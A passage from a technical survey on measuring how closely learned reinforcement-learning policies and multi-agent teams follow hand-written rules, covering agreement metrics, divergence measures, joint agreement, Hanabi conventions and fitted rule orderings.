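A random program from the same pool matches 73.3 per cent of actions, so the practical scale runs from about 73 to 100 per cent. The rebuilt programs get 78 per cent of the way up that scale, with a small advantage because each is the best of five attempts. In another test, Bashir and colleagues added 23 lines of useless code to each original before asking for the explanation. The rebuilt programs then matched 73.2 per cent of actions, which is no better than a random program, though it could look fairly good without that comparison.

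Kappa would not have removed this problem. If every program sends an idle worker to the nearest resources, the programs agree more often than their action frequencies alone would predict. This agreement is real, so kappa counts it, but it does not show which strategy a program follows. In the parcel task, if all five actions are equally common under each policy, the expected agreement is 20 per cent, and kappa is 0.94 for Split and 0.88 for Nearest. Both values are high, even though the learned policy follows Nearest in only a fifth of the diagnostic states.

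A baseline like the random program from the same pool shows how much of an agreement rate is routine. For a hand-written rule, researchers can get a similar baseline by comparing the learned policy with several other sensible rules for the same task. They can also report agreement separately for different kinds of decision, such as collecting, building and attacking. Bashir and colleagues also recorded the match results in the table and counted the units each program built and the resources it gathered. They point out that match results are uninformative if nearly every program beats the opponents, and that the counts don't show what the units did.

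### Policies that output probabilities

When a learned policy draws its actions at random, its agreement rate with itself is below 100%. For example, two independent draws from a policy that goes left or right with equal probability match only half the time.

Comparing the probabilities directly avoids this. The total variation distance between two policies in a state s is

TV(s) = ½ Σ |π(a|s) − h(a|s)|,

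where the sum covers all actions and π(a|s) is the probability that π gives to action a in state s. It is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the policies have no action in common. It also equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies assign to any group of actions. Averaging it over the log gives one figure for the whole comparison.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, usually shortened to KL, is

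KL(π‖h) = Σ π(a|s) log(π(a|s)/h(a|s)).

The KL divergence D(π‖h) measures how badly the heuristic h predicts actions that come from the learned policy π. It is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical, has no upper limit, and usually changes if π and h swap places.

Most hand-written rules are deterministic, so they give one action a probability of 1 and the others 0. The total variation distance between a network and such a rule is 1 minus the probability that the network gives to the rule's action. For example, if a parcel robot's network gives "right" a probability of 0.7, "left" and "up" 0.1 each, and "down" and "stay" 0.05 each, and the rule's action is "right", the distance is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. Averaged over the log, this distance is the expected rate of disagreement when the network samples its actions from its probabilities.

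KL(π‖h), by contrast, is infinite in this state, because the network sometimes goes left and the rule gives that action a probability of 0. One such state makes the average over the whole log infinite. In the other direction, KL(h‖π) reduces to −log π(h(s)|s), which here is −log 0.7, or 0.36 with natural logarithms. This is finite as long as the network gives the rule's action some probability, but it rises steeply when that probability is small. At a probability of 0.01 it is 4.6, so a few such states can dominate the average.

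A common way to keep the KL divergence finite is to let the rule make occasional random mistakes, but the result then depends on how likely those mistakes are. If the rule moves right with probability 0.96 and takes each other action with probability 0.01, KL(π‖h) is 0.40. Lowering the probability of each other action to 0.0001 hardly changes the rule, but it raises KL(π‖h) to 1.75, more than four times as large. Total variation distance is therefore usually the better choice for comparing a network with a deterministic rule.

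Neither measure replaces the agreement rate for a controller that always takes its most likely action. If such a controller is a network that gives the rule's action a probability of 0.51 in every state, it behaves exactly like the rule, but its total variation distance from the rule is 0.49. The distance is still somewhat informative, because it shows that the network came close to choosing differently.

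### Continuous actions

Steering angles and jet strengths can take any value in a range, so two policies almost never choose exactly the same action. The mean absolute difference,

(1/N) Σ |π(sᵢ) − h(sᵢ)|,

shows how far apart they are on average. Without the absolute value, positive and negative differences can cancel, but the result shows whether one policy consistently acts more strongly than the other. Either figure needs something to compare it with. One useful baseline is the single constant action with the lowest mean absolute difference from the rule, which is the median of the rule's actions. If a learned policy is no closer to the rule than that constant is, the comparison gives no sign that it follows the rule from state to state.

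An average can hide how the differences are spread across states. Two policies that are 0.03 apart in all of 100 states have the same mean difference as two that are identical in 97 states and 1 apart in the other three. Measuring the share of states in which the actions are within a fixed distance of each other, called a tolerance band, separates the two cases. With a band of 0.05, the shares are 100 and 97 per cent. Because a wide enough band will make any two policies agree, the width should come from the task, for example from the smallest change in a jet's strength that affects the flow.

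Garnier and colleagues used both measures to compare their readable program for the cylinder jets with the PPO and SAC networks on the same 400 observations.

| Pair | Mean absolute difference | Within 0.05 |
|---|---:|---:|
| PPO and the program | 0.2852 | 21.75% |
| SAC and the program | 0.3406 | 14.5% |
| PPO and SAC | 0.1728 | – |

PPO is slightly closer to the program than the other network is, but the two networks are much closer to each other than either is to the program. PPO comes within 0.05 of the program in only 87 of the 400 states. The program therefore describes both networks poorly. Without the third row, readers could easily conclude that PPO had learned the program's strategy.

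The choice of states also affects these figures. The 400 observations came from random runs, runs of the program, runs of the networks and runs that mixed policies. PPO and the program differed more in states from random runs and in the first part of a controlled run, and became more alike once the flow had settled. The difference would probably be smaller than 0.2852 in the PPO network's normal operation, but Garnier and colleagues don't report this figure separately.

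Directions need their own measure, because 359 degrees and 1 degree are only 2 degrees apart, but subtracting one from the other gives 358. *Improved Reinforcement Learning Pushing Policies via Heuristic Rules*, the early study of a robot that pushes objects, used the error

e = ½(1 − cos(θ_h − θ_p)),

where θ_p is the direction of the learned policy's push and θ_h is the direction the heuristic would have chosen. The error is 0 for identical directions, 0.5 for directions at right angles and 1 for opposite ones. Random directions average 0.5. The scale compresses small angles, so an error of 0.2, which sounds small, corresponds to a difference of 53 degrees.

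The researchers compared the plain learned policy with two others, one penalized in training for pushes that departed from the global (whole-table) heuristic and the other for pushes that departed from the local one. Measured against the global heuristic, the policy trained towards it had noticeably more errors between 0 and 0.2 than the plain policy did. Measured against the local heuristic, the plain policy and the policy trained towards that heuristic had almost the same distribution of errors. The researchers therefore judged the plain policy to be closer to the local heuristic, since it matched that heuristic about as well as a policy trained to follow it.

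The plain policy succeeded in 89.1 per cent of scenes. Training towards the global heuristic raised this to 94.8 per cent, while training towards the local one raised it only to 92.3 per cent. The researchers took this as some support for the idea that the plain policy already resembled the local heuristic, since one would then expect a smaller gain. They also argue that a discount factor of 0.9 and a limit on the length of each push encourage the policy to focus on nearby space.

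The evidence is suggestive but indirect. The conclusion rests on the shapes of the error distributions, without an average error for either heuristic, and the specially trained policies may not have followed their heuristics closely. A more direct test would use only scenes where the two heuristics push in clearly different directions, which are the continuous version of diagnostic states. It would count how often the plain policy's push is closer to each heuristic's.

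### Comparing lists of rules

Another approach is to extract a list of simple rules from each policy and compare the lists. Liu did this with eight networks that had learned to balance a pole from different random starts. Four measurements describe the pole and its cart, and Liu divided the range of each into four bins, giving 4⁴ = 256 categories of state. Each rule pairs a category with an action. A network's list included a rule if, during training, the network had taken that action at least 8 times in that category and in at least 70 per cent of its visits to it.

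The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two lists of rules as the number of rules that appear in both, divided by the number that appear in at least one. The average over all 28 pairs of networks was 0.56. Liu looked more closely at one pair, whose index was 0.58. Their lists both had rules for 77 of the same categories and gave the same action in each. Yet the two networks agreed in only 51.38 per cent of new states, about the level of chance.

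Two networks can share a rule and still often act differently, because a rule describes only what a network mostly does in a category. If each follows the rule in 70 per cent of the states in a category, and their exceptions fall in different states, they agree in only 40 per cent of that category. Liu considers the coarse categories a possible cause of the mismatch. The networks also visit different states, and each hardly varied its action in the states the other visited. The Jaccard index counts every rule once, however often its category occurs, whereas the agreement rate gives more weight to common situations. Finally, the rule lists came from the networks' behaviour during training, while the agreement test used the finished networks.

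A single clear case is enough to show that measuring overlap between lists can't replace comparing actions. Liu tested only one pair this way, so the experiment doesn't show how often the two measures diverge.

The way of recording actions can also change how well the extracted rules seem to perform, as in Liu's combined policy for the two-part pendulum. When rules from different networks' lists gave different actions, this policy followed the rule with the highest confidence, meaning the share of visits in which the network had taken that action. When the rules came from randomly drawn actions, this method did worse than choosing among the conflicting rules at random (−443 against −187). When they came from each network's most likely actions, it did better (−142 against −234).

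The lists can differ partly because of the 70 per cent threshold. If a network gives an action a probability of 0.55 throughout a category, randomly drawn actions will usually fall short of the threshold and produce no rule, while the most likely actions will produce a rule with 100 per cent confidence. The eight lists grew from 1,694 rules in total to 2,434 when Liu switched to the most likely actions. The rules covered almost the same share of the combined policy's decisions (95.7 per cent before and 95.4 per cent after), so better coverage can't explain the improvement. Whether the networks in the final test drew their actions at random or took the most likely ones changed the score by only about 8 points. In the pole-balancing task, rules from randomly drawn actions did slightly better, averaging 206 against 191 out of a maximum of 500.

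## Comparing whole teams of agents

The agreement rates in the previous section are calculated from each robot's moves separately. But a rule such as Split is a plan for several robots, and it works only if they all carry out their parts. Averaging the robots' agreement rates can make a team seem to follow a plan that it rarely carries out. The average can also be low for a team that follows the plan with the parts swapped.

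### Joint agreement

Joint agreement is the share of moments at which every agent takes the action that the rule gives it. Teams with the same average agreement can differ widely in joint agreement, depending on how often their agents' mismatches coincide. Suppose each of ten robots matches a rule at 95 per cent of 1,000 moments, so that each has 50 mismatches. If all ten mismatch at the same 50 moments, joint agreement is 95 per cent. If the mismatches are independent, it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. If no two robots mismatch at the same moment, 500 moments contain a mismatch and joint agreement is 50 per cent.

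For agents with agreement rates a₁, …, aₙ, joint agreement J always lies within these bounds:

max(0, 1 − Σ(1 − aᵢ)) ≤ J ≤ min aᵢ.

Comparing J with the product of the separate rates helps, because the two would be equal if the mismatches were independent. If J is well above the product, the robots tend to deviate from the rule together, and the team may have a different plan for certain situations, such as a crowded aisle. If J is below it, the robots tend to deviate one at a time, perhaps because one steps aside while the others carry on.

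Joint agreement, J, usually falls as a team grows, so 60 per cent reflects closer agreement per agent in a team of ten robots than in a team of two. For a team of n agents, the nth root of J gives the equivalent rate per agent, which is 77 per cent for the two robots and 95 per cent for the ten. As with single-agent rates, kappa or a random baseline shows how much of the agreement is due to chance.

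The earlier six-step run, in which the learned parcel robots follow Halves, shows how misleading the average can be. Nearest matches all of B's moves and none of A's, so its average agreement is 50 per cent, but its joint agreement is 0 because the robots never both follow it at the same step. Split scores 83 per cent on both measures because its only two mismatches occur at the same step.

Researchers who forecast how people move through a shared space face a similar problem. They often let a model make several guesses and score only the best one. Suppose two people are about to meet in a corridor, and the model's first guess is right only about one of them and its second only about the other. Choosing the best guess for each person separately gives the model a perfect score, although neither guess is right about both people. *Joint Metrics Matter* (2023) argues that such scores can be overly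 optimistic, and recommends averaging the error over everyone in the scene before choosing the best guess. *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025) notes that most work still reports per-agent scores, which can hide forecasts that contradict each other.

### Interchangeable roles

Joint agreement can also be too strict. Suppose both parcel robots start in the middle cell of a row of eleven, with a parcel at each end. A rule assigns the parcels once, at the start, sending A left and B right. The learned pair does the reverse. The robots' moves never match the rule's, so individual and joint agreement are both 0, yet each robot still handles one parcel and the team finishes in the same five steps.

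The remedy is to treat "fetch the left parcel" and "fetch the right parcel" as roles, calculate joint agreement for every way of giving the roles to the robots, and take the highest figure:

J* = max over σ of (1/N) Σₜ m_σ(sₜ).

Here σ is an assignment of roles to robots, and m_σ(s) is 1 if every robot does what its assigned role requires in state s, and 0 otherwise. The researcher works out each role's action from the position of the robot that holds it. In the example, J* is 100 per cent.

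There are only two ways to assign two robots to two roles, but 3,628,800 ways to assign ten robots to ten roles. The researcher can avoid trying them all by making a table of how often each robot matches each role. A standard assignment algorithm then quickly finds the assignment with the highest average agreement. That assignment is also a sensible first guess for joint agreement, though another may score higher.

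An assignment should normally last for a whole run, or at least until the robots finish a task. Otherwise, two robots that step back and forth in opposite directions would match the rule perfectly at every step without reaching a parcel. Choosing the best assignment also raises chance agreement. If each robot goes left or right at random, the pair matches one fixed assignment at a quarter of steps, but matches either of the two assignments at half of steps. The random baseline's best assignment therefore needs to be chosen in the same way as the learned team's.

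Reassigning roles hides a difference that matters when the robots aren't interchangeable. If robot A is slower or has a nearly flat battery, it matters which parcel it fetches. The difference also matters when a partner changes. If someone replaces the learned robot B with one that follows the original rule, both robots go right and neither fetches the left parcel. Reporting agreement both with and without reassignment shows whether a team differs from the rule only in which robot does what.

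### What the team gets done

Some descriptions of a team don't depend on individual actions. Coverage is the share of places or targets that at least one agent attends to. Division of labour is how the work splits between the agents. If two identical agents swap roles, coverage stays the same, and so does the division of labour if we ignore which agent has which role.

But like returns, these quantities can be the same under different rules. In the run that follows Halves, robot B collects both parcels, as it would under Nearest, while Split would give each robot one. The division of labour therefore suggests that the pair follows Nearest, even though its joint agreement with Nearest is 0. Joint agreement suggests Split, but the pair actually follows Halves. The distance each robot travels would distinguish Halves from Nearest, because A stands still under Halves but walks the whole time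 under Nearest. As with diagnostic states, the useful team-level quantities are those on which the candidate rules differ.

### The distance between two agents' policies

If agents divide labour, their policies should also differ. *Measuring Policy Distance for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Pu and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to measure these differences.

Two agents can be compared by giving them the same observations and measuring how much their action probabilities differ, but only if they have the same set of actions. Even then, some measures give arbitrary results. In an example from Hu and colleagues, three agents have five numbered actions and always choose actions 1, 4 and 5 respectively. The Wasserstein distance measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. It is 3 between the first two agents and 1 between the last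 two, but only because of how the actions are numbered. Action 4 may be no more similar to action 5 than to action 1.

Their multi-agent policy distance replaces the action probabilities with a learned code:

1. Run the team, and record observations and the probabilities that each agent gives to its actions.
2. Train a network called an encoder, which takes an observation and an agent's action probabilities and outputs a probability distribution over a few hidden numbers.
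3. At the same time, train a second network, the decoder, to reconstruct the action probabilities from the observation and a random draw of the hidden numbers. The training penalizes reconstruction errors, and also penalizes hidden distributions that stray far from a standard bell-shaped one.
4. For each observation, measure the Wasserstein distance between the two agents' hidden distributions, where the numbering of the actions no longer matters.
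5. Add up these distances over the sampled observations.

In symbols, the distance between agents i and j is

d(i, j) = ∫ W[pᵢ(z|o), pⱼ(z|o)] do,

where o is an observation, z stands for the hidden numbers, p is an agent's distribution over them and W is the Wasserstein distance. Sampling approximates the integral. If the agents observe different things, the method pads their observations to a common format.

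Hu and colleagues tested the measure on 15 agents with separate networks, five in each of three colours. Each agent had to reach the landmark of its own colour. After 10,000 training steps, agents of the same colour were less than 1.1 apart, and agents of different colours were more than 2.1 apart. The gap remained when the researchers shuffled the observations so that different agents received the same information in different orders.

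A customized version compares one chosen aspect of behaviour. The encoder receives the same inputs, but the decoder predicts a quantity the researcher picks, such as the agent's distance from a landmark one step later. When the decoder predicted the distance to landmark 1, the policies of agents of different colours were about three times as far apart as those of agents of the same colour. When it predicted the distance to the agent's own landmark, every pair of policies was less than 0.01 apart. The first result shows that the agents go to different places, which a researcher who compared only their movements would see as three different policies. The second shows that they all follow the same rule, "go to your own landmark".

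The figure of 0.01 needs some care. An agent's distance from a landmark changes little in one step, so a decoder might predict it well from the observation alone. The hidden numbers would then be nearly the same for every agent, however it behaved. The test with landmark 1 is reassuring, because the same set-up did show differences there.

A researcher could also include a hand-written rule as an extra agent and measure each learned agent's distance from it. These distances would need a reference point, since their units have no meaning outside one trained encoder. In the landmark task, the reference could be the distance between two agents of the same colour. The measure compares agents only in pairs and one observation at a time, so it can't replace joint agreement.

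### Comparing agents through extracted rules

Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues first extract a short list of rules from each agent to make the comparison readable (*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, 2026). Inductive logic programming searches for compact if-then rules that fit recorded examples, here an agent's states and actions. One rule for a warehouse robot amounts to "go forward if you are carrying nothing and a requested shelf is at most one cell to the north".

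They then measure two distances between the lists. Syntactic distance measures how differently the rules are written. For each action, it is 1 minus the Jaccard index of the two lists' conditions, the same measure of overlap that Liu used for the pole-balancing networks. Semantic distance measures how much the rules' recommendations differ. It is 1 minus the Jaccard index of the two lists' recommendations in each state, averaged over many states.

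Suppose one robot's only rule for turning left is "turn left if a shelf is within two cells to the west", and another robot has the same rule with three cells instead of two. The syntactic distance for that action is 1, the maximum, because the conditions are not identical. The semantic distance is small because the rules differ only when the shelf is exactly three cells away.

In the warehouse task, two robots work together to deliver requested shelves. During training, the syntactic distance between their rules hardly fell, while the semantic distance fell for every action except turning right. The rules came to select more similar actions while remaining about as different in form.

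The second task, Simple Adversary, has two "good" agents that know which of two landmarks is the goal, and an adversary that doesn't. The good agents get more reward when one of them is near the goal and the adversary is far from it. As expected, the semantic distance between the good agents and the adversary was very high. But the two good agents, which had the same aim, differed from each other nearly as much. Veronese and colleagues think this is most likely because each covers a different landmark. Recording which landmark each agent stays near would test this. If they are right, a single rule for both agents would describe at most one of them well, so the rule would need two roles.

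These distances are reliable only if the lists describe the agents' behavior well. The activation rate is the share of an agent's actions that its own list recommends in the states where the agent took them. In the warehouse, it rose during training from about 8 per cent to almost 30 per cent, so the lists still miss most of what the robots do. It is also a lenient measure, because recommending other actions as well doesn't lower a list's score. A list that recommended every action in every state would score 100 per cent. The fall in semantic distance is therefore only weak evidence that the two robots themselves became more alike.

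### Conventions in Hanabi

A convention is an arbitrary choice that works because all agents in a team share it, such as always passing on the left. Much of the research on conventions uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. The team builds five coloured stacks, each from 1 to 5, and scores a point for each card it adds, up to 25. A player can play a card, discard one or give a hint that identifies all of a partner's cards of one colour or number. Hints are limited, and a third failed play ends the game.

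Hanabi players get too few hints to identify every card, so good players give hints extra meaning. Programmers write such meanings into rule-based bots, where anyone can read them. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) describes two of these bots. In FireFlower, a hint generally means "play this card". HatBot uses arithmetic to pack a recommendation for each of the other players into a single hint.

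Learned agents can develop conventions that nobody has written down. Bard and colleagues trained agents separately with the same algorithm and found that agents with similar scores could use hints in very different ways. To find out what the hints meant, they tabulated how often an agent responded to each of its partner's actions with each possible action. For one agent, a hint of any colour led to a discard of the fourth card about 40 per cent of the time, although such discards made up only 10 per cent of all its actions. Another agent used different colours to show which card to play. The ten best agents each averaged at least 20 points with a copy of themselves, but scores dropped sharply when they played with each other, in some cases almost to zero. In early trials that paired learned agents with the rule-based SmartBot, SmartBot always crashed because the learned agents made moves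 its programmer had assumed would never occur.

Jeon and Kim (2023), in *Behavioral Differences is the Key of Ad-hoc Team Cooperation*, gave learned Hanabi agents and six rule-based bots the same 52,000 states and report that their choices differed in more than 45,000. But their formula counts each mismatch twice, so if 45,000 is the raw score, the choices differed in about 22,500 states, or 43 per cent. No pair of a learned agent and a bot averaged more than 8 points, while the learned agents scored almost 20 with copies of themselves. Jeon and Kim also found a correlation of −0.978 between how differently two agents act and how well they play together. The agents fall into distinct groups, so this correlation may mostly reflect differences between the groups.

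Some mismatches with a bot are trivial. *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners* (2020) notes that a few sentences can describe each of these bots, but that the code contains surprising detail. For example, when several hints would satisfy a rule, some bots choose at random and others prefer colours to numbers. A fair comparison should accept any hint that fits the rule.

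Other mismatches arise because agents learn the opposite of the rule, which works equally well. *Learning to Coordinate with Humans using Action Features* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a simpler game. One player knows which of its partner's cards is the target and shows one of its own cards as a hint, and the partner guesses. With one network design, separately trained agents split into two groups. One group hinted with the card most similar to the target, and the other with a card that had nothing in common with it. Agents coordinated almost perfectly within their own group but scored close to zero with agents from the other. A researcher who tested only "show the most similar card" would conclude that the second group followed no sensible rule, so it is worth testing a rule's opposite as well as swapped roles.

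### Measuring how much a hint conveys

Comparing actions shows that conventions differ, but not how much a team relies on them. In Hanabi it is possible to estimate this. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, calculate the exact probability that each play would fail if the player knew only what the hints literally state and which cards are visible. The convention gap is

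average predicted failure rate − actual failure rate.

In one worked example, a player knows from hints that a card is red or blue and has a number from 2 to 5. The next cards needed are the red 2 and the blue 4. Eight unseen cards fit the hints, and three of them are playable, so the predicted chance of failure is 5/8. If players make many such plays and fail far less often than that, they must be getting information from another source, such as their partner's choice of hint.

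Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap approaches zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the partner's choices convey nothing beyond their literal content, and the player uses only what it has seen in the game. A positive gap doesn't prove that there is a convention, because a partner who simply tends to point out playable cards also produces a positive gap. A convention may also exist when the gap is zero. Pairs of simple rule-based bots had a gap of −0.6 percentage points, largely because most of their plays were certain to succeed anyway.

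Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents*, use the gap to identify which conventions players rely on. They studied five levels of learned agents. Level 1 learned to take its partner's past actions only at face value. Each later level learned to interpret those actions as though the previous level had chosen them, so it could infer more from a hint. The human games came from an online community that publishes and teaches its conventions.

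| | Level 1 | Level 5 | Humans |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gap over all plays (points) | +1.6 | +21.7 | +26.2 |
| Share of plays made right after a colour hint on that card | 18.1% | 40.4% | 29.0% |
| Gap on those plays (points) | +1.0 | +40.3 | +40.9 |
| Share of plays made right after a colour hint on a different card | 0.40% | 0.28% | 2.64% |
| Gap on those plays (points) | – | +13.7 | +61.3 |

About three quarters of level 5's gap comes from plays made right after a colour hint. Going by the hints' literal meaning, 41.1 per cent of these plays should fail, but only 0.8 per cent do. This suggests a short rule that a person could have written: "If your partner names a card's colour, play it." Humans use this convention about as successfully, and they also use one that the agents hardly ever use, in which a hint about one card means that the partner should play another. The gap doesn't measure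 skill, since level 5 averages 24.16 points and the human games average 18.52.

Pairing agents of different levels shows what happens when only the receiver of a hint follows a convention. When level 5 plays with level 1, it still plays cards right after colour hints, but these plays fail 13.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 1 per cent when it plays with a copy of itself. The mixed pair averages 19.33 points, less than the 21.09 that two level-1 agents score. Level 5's policy is the same in both cases, so explaining its success requires a description of what its partner means by a hint as well as a rule that describes its own actions.

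Fukushima and Puphal also stopped level-5 agents from playing a card immediately after a colour hint. The average score fell by 2.03 points, but the agents made many of the blocked plays later. Forbidding them to play any card when hints had revealed only its colour lowered the score by 5.77 points. The researchers also tested the eight kinds of play that contributed most to the gap. The losses from blocking each kind separately added up to 0.77 points, while blocking all eight together lowered the score by 1.84. The agents can evidently replace one convention with another, so a convention's share of the gap is a poor guide to how much the team would lose without it.

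### Naming a learned strategy

Researchers sometimes give a learned strategy the name of a familiar one without calculating an agreement rate. In *Emergence of Chemotactic Strategies with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tovey, Lohrmann and Holm (2024) trained simulated microscopic swimmers to find the source of a chemical. The bacterium *E. coli* does this by "run and tumble", in which it swims straight for a while, then turns in a random new direction. Its runs last longer when conditions are improving.

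The swimmers in each simulation share one network. Its only input is the change in concentration since the last decision, and it chooses whether to swim forward, turn clockwise, turn anticlockwise or do nothing. Tovey and colleagues trained many such networks for swimmers of different shapes, sizes and speeds. The successful swimmers' paths were so similar that they hardly distinguished one strategy from another. The researchers therefore fed each network a range of inputs, recorded its action probabilities and used a clustering algorithm to sort the results into four groups. They then named each group based on its action probabilities.

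| Strategy | Share of successful networks | Behaviour |
|---|---:|---|
| Run and Rotate | 83.49% | Swim if the concentration is rising, turn if it is falling |
| Gradient Gliding | 12.88% | Nearly always swim, and sometimes turn if the change is very small |
| Brownian Piloting | 3.63% | Swim if the concentration is rising, otherwise drift |

The names help distinguish strategies that look alike from outside. Brownian Piloting, for example, appeared mainly in small swimmers. The random motion of the fluid turns these swimmers more strongly than they can turn themselves, so it makes sense for them to wait for the fluid to turn them.

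However, 83 per cent is the share of networks placed in one group, and doesn't measure how often any of them acts like a bacterium. The algorithm had to put every network into one of the four groups, including those that mixed strategies or behaved unusually. One unusual network swam only when the concentration was falling.

Run and Rotate also differs from run and tumble in that each network using it always turns in the same direction, whereas a bacterium's new direction is random. States that call for repeated turns would therefore help distinguish the two rules. If the concentration is still falling after one clockwise turn, Run and Rotate predicts another clockwise turn, while a rule that picks a random direction each time predicts an anticlockwise turn half the time.

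The set-up itself makes some resemblance likely. Tovey and colleagues modelled the swimmers' sensor and actions on those of bacteria and rewarded the swimmers only for moving towards the source. A swimmer with a single number as input has few simple strategies available, and one of them is to continue if things are improving and otherwise turn.

Although the study uses multi-agent learning, its labels describe individual behaviour. Each swimmer senses only the chemical and earns its own reward, and the swimmers affect each other physically only when very close. The swimmers in a simulation may all turn clockwise because they share a network, but this isn't a convention, since no swimmer benefits from the others turning the same way.

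## Describing a learned policy as a combination of rules

The comparisons so far have tested one rule at a time, but a learned policy may follow different rules in different situations. In the earlier log of 1,000 parcel decisions, Split and Nearest differed in 100, and the learned robots followed Split in 70 of these and Nearest in 20. Those 20 could be scattered errors, or they could have something in common, such as a parcel in a cell next to the robot. In that case, "take a parcel you are next to, otherwise follow Split" would describe the robots better than either rule alone.

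### Three ways to combine rules

That description is a priority order. Each rule in it has a condition, and the highest-ranked rule whose condition holds decides the action.

A weighted score instead rates every option, and the policy picks the option with the highest total. A parcel robot could give each parcel the score

w × (partner's distance) − (own distance),

so that parcels far from its partner become more attractive as w grows. When w is 0, this is simply Nearest. In the row of twelve cells, with robot A in cell 1, robot B in cell 8 and parcels in cells 7 and 12, B gives the parcel in cell 7 a score of 6w − 1 and the one in cell 12 a score of 11w − 4. If w is below 0.6, B goes left, as it would under Nearest. If w is above 0.6, B goes right, as it would under Split.

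With switching by condition, a separate test determines which rule to follow. An example is "follow Split if your partner is within five cells, and Nearest otherwise".

A lower-ranked rule in a priority order never overrides a higher one, however strongly it favors a different action, whereas a weighted score lets several small considerations together outweigh a large one. Switching is the most flexible form because the test that chooses between rules can use information that none of the rules uses.

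Researchers fit a combination of rules to the learned policy's logged decisions. The fitted model's fidelity is the rate at which it agrees with the policy. A fidelity of 90 per cent is less impressive than 90 per cent agreement with a rule written beforehand, because the model was fitted to match the policy.

### Ranking expert rules in a football game

An early method for teams produces a priority order for each agent. *MARLeME* (Kazhdan, Shams and Liò, 2020) applied it to Takeaway, a simulated football game in which four keepers pass a ball and three takers try to win it. The keepers follow hand-written code, while each taker learns independently. An episode ends when a taker gets the ball or the ball leaves the field, so short episodes are better for the takers.

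The method needs a set of rules from experts, and Kazhdan and colleagues took theirs from earlier research on the game.

| Rule | Condition | Action |
|---|---|---|
| TackleBall | This taker is the closest to the ball holder | Tackle the ball |
| OpenKeeper | A keeper is in a fairly open position | Mark that keeper |
| FarKeeper | A keeper is far from all the takers | Mark that keeper |
| MinAngle | Seen from the ball holder, this taker has the smallest angle to a keeper | Mark that keeper |
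| MinDist | This taker is the closest to a keeper | Mark that keeper |

Each marking rule has a separate version for each of the four keepers, so a taker has 17 rules in all. The method then works out an order from the log:

1. For each logged decision, list the rules whose conditions held.
2. Separate the rules that recommended the taker's actual action from those that recommended something else.
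3. Give each rule that was right one point over each rule that was wrong.
4. Delete every preference that has fewer points than a chosen threshold. This is meant to remove loops, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.
5. Sort the rules so that the order respects all the remaining preferences. Where these leave a choice, use a default order that the user supplies.

Suppose TackleBall, MinDist for keeper 2 and OpenKeeper for keeper 3 all apply, and the taker marks keeper 2. MinDist gains a point over each of the other two rules. TackleBall and OpenKeeper gain no points over each other, because neither matches the taker's action.

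To choose an action, the extracted model finds the rules that apply, and higher-ranked rules defeat the lower-ranked ones they conflict with. Two rules conflict if they assign different actions to one taker or the same action to two takers. Each model therefore includes rules for the taker's teammates, and a taker may leave a keeper alone because a high-ranked rule assigns that keeper to a teammate.

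The threshold can discard good evidence because the points are totals rather than rates. If A beats B 300 times and B beats A 280 times, the threshold must be above 280 to break the loop. That same threshold deletes a preference for C over D that won 200 times out of 200, and the user's default order may then determine which ranks higher. Rules whose conditions rarely occur are the most likely to lose evidence this way. Readers of the final order need to know which parts came from the log and which from the default.

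#### The roles and how well they fit

TackleBall came first for all three takers. The next four rules differed:

| Taker | Rules ranked second to fifth | Fidelity |
|---|---|---:|
| 1 | MinAngle and MinDist, for keepers 2 and 3 | 0.86 |
| 2 | MinAngle, MinDist, OpenKeeper and FarKeeper, all for keeper 3 | 0.68 |
| 3 | MinAngle, MinDist, OpenKeeper and FarKeeper, all for keeper 4 | 0.84 |

Kazhdan and colleagues interpret these as specialized roles, suggesting that one taker challenges the ball holder while the other two spread out and cut off passes to distant keepers. All three takers used the same learning algorithm, so any specialization arose during training.

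A rule's rank doesn't show how often it determines a taker's action. TackleBall overrides the other rules whenever it applies, but it normally applies to only one taker at a time, the one closest to the ball holder. If the three takers were closest equally often, TackleBall would determine about a third of each one's decisions, and lower-ranked rules would determine the rest. Listing each rule's share of decisions alongside its rank would be useful.

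The model for taker 2 mispredicts 32 per cent of the taker's decisions. Its order still looks as tidy as the others because sorting always produces an order, however badly it fits. "Taker 2 marks keeper 3" is therefore a much weaker explanation than the similar statement about taker 3, and readers should check that the model predicted an individual decision correctly before using the statement to explain it.

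Kazhdan and colleagues suggest a more flexible model for taker 2, for example one with more rules. Adding rules would help if the taker follows a rule that nobody included. But the taker might also rank the existing rules differently in different situations, which no single order can express. Checking the mismatches could show which problem is more common. If an applicable rule recommended the taker's action but another rule outranked it, the problem is the order, and if no applicable rule recommended the action, a rule is missing.

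The weak fit also affects the description of the team, because an account of who covers whom needs all three models to be right at once. If the three fidelities come from the same moments, all three models must be right together between 38 and 68 per cent of the time. If their errors were independent, the figure would be 49 per cent.

Kazhdan and colleagues also ran the extracted models in place of the takers. Over 1,000 episodes, the average length was 10.71 seconds, about 12 per cent longer than the original team's 9.55 seconds. They did not test a team that used the same rules in a different order. Expert rules may work reasonably well in many orders, so it is hard to tell how much of the performance comes from the order the method found.

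### Weighting scores at a traffic junction

A weighted score suits traffic signal control because the controller has to balance quantities against each other. MaxPressure, a simple example, gives green to the phase with the highest total pressure, where pressure is upstream traffic minus downstream traffic.

Xie and colleagues, whose fitted rules came up earlier, use a more general score for each phase p:

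U(p) = f(x_p) + β_p.

Here x_p stands for the phase's traffic measurements, and f is a formula that every junction in a network shares. The local offset β_p is a fixed number, and each phase at each junction has its own. The signal shows green for the phase with the highest U.

For Hangzhou3, the simulated junction in the earlier example, the formula is

f = (total pressure) + (highest pressure in any one direction) + 0.15 if the phase is already green.

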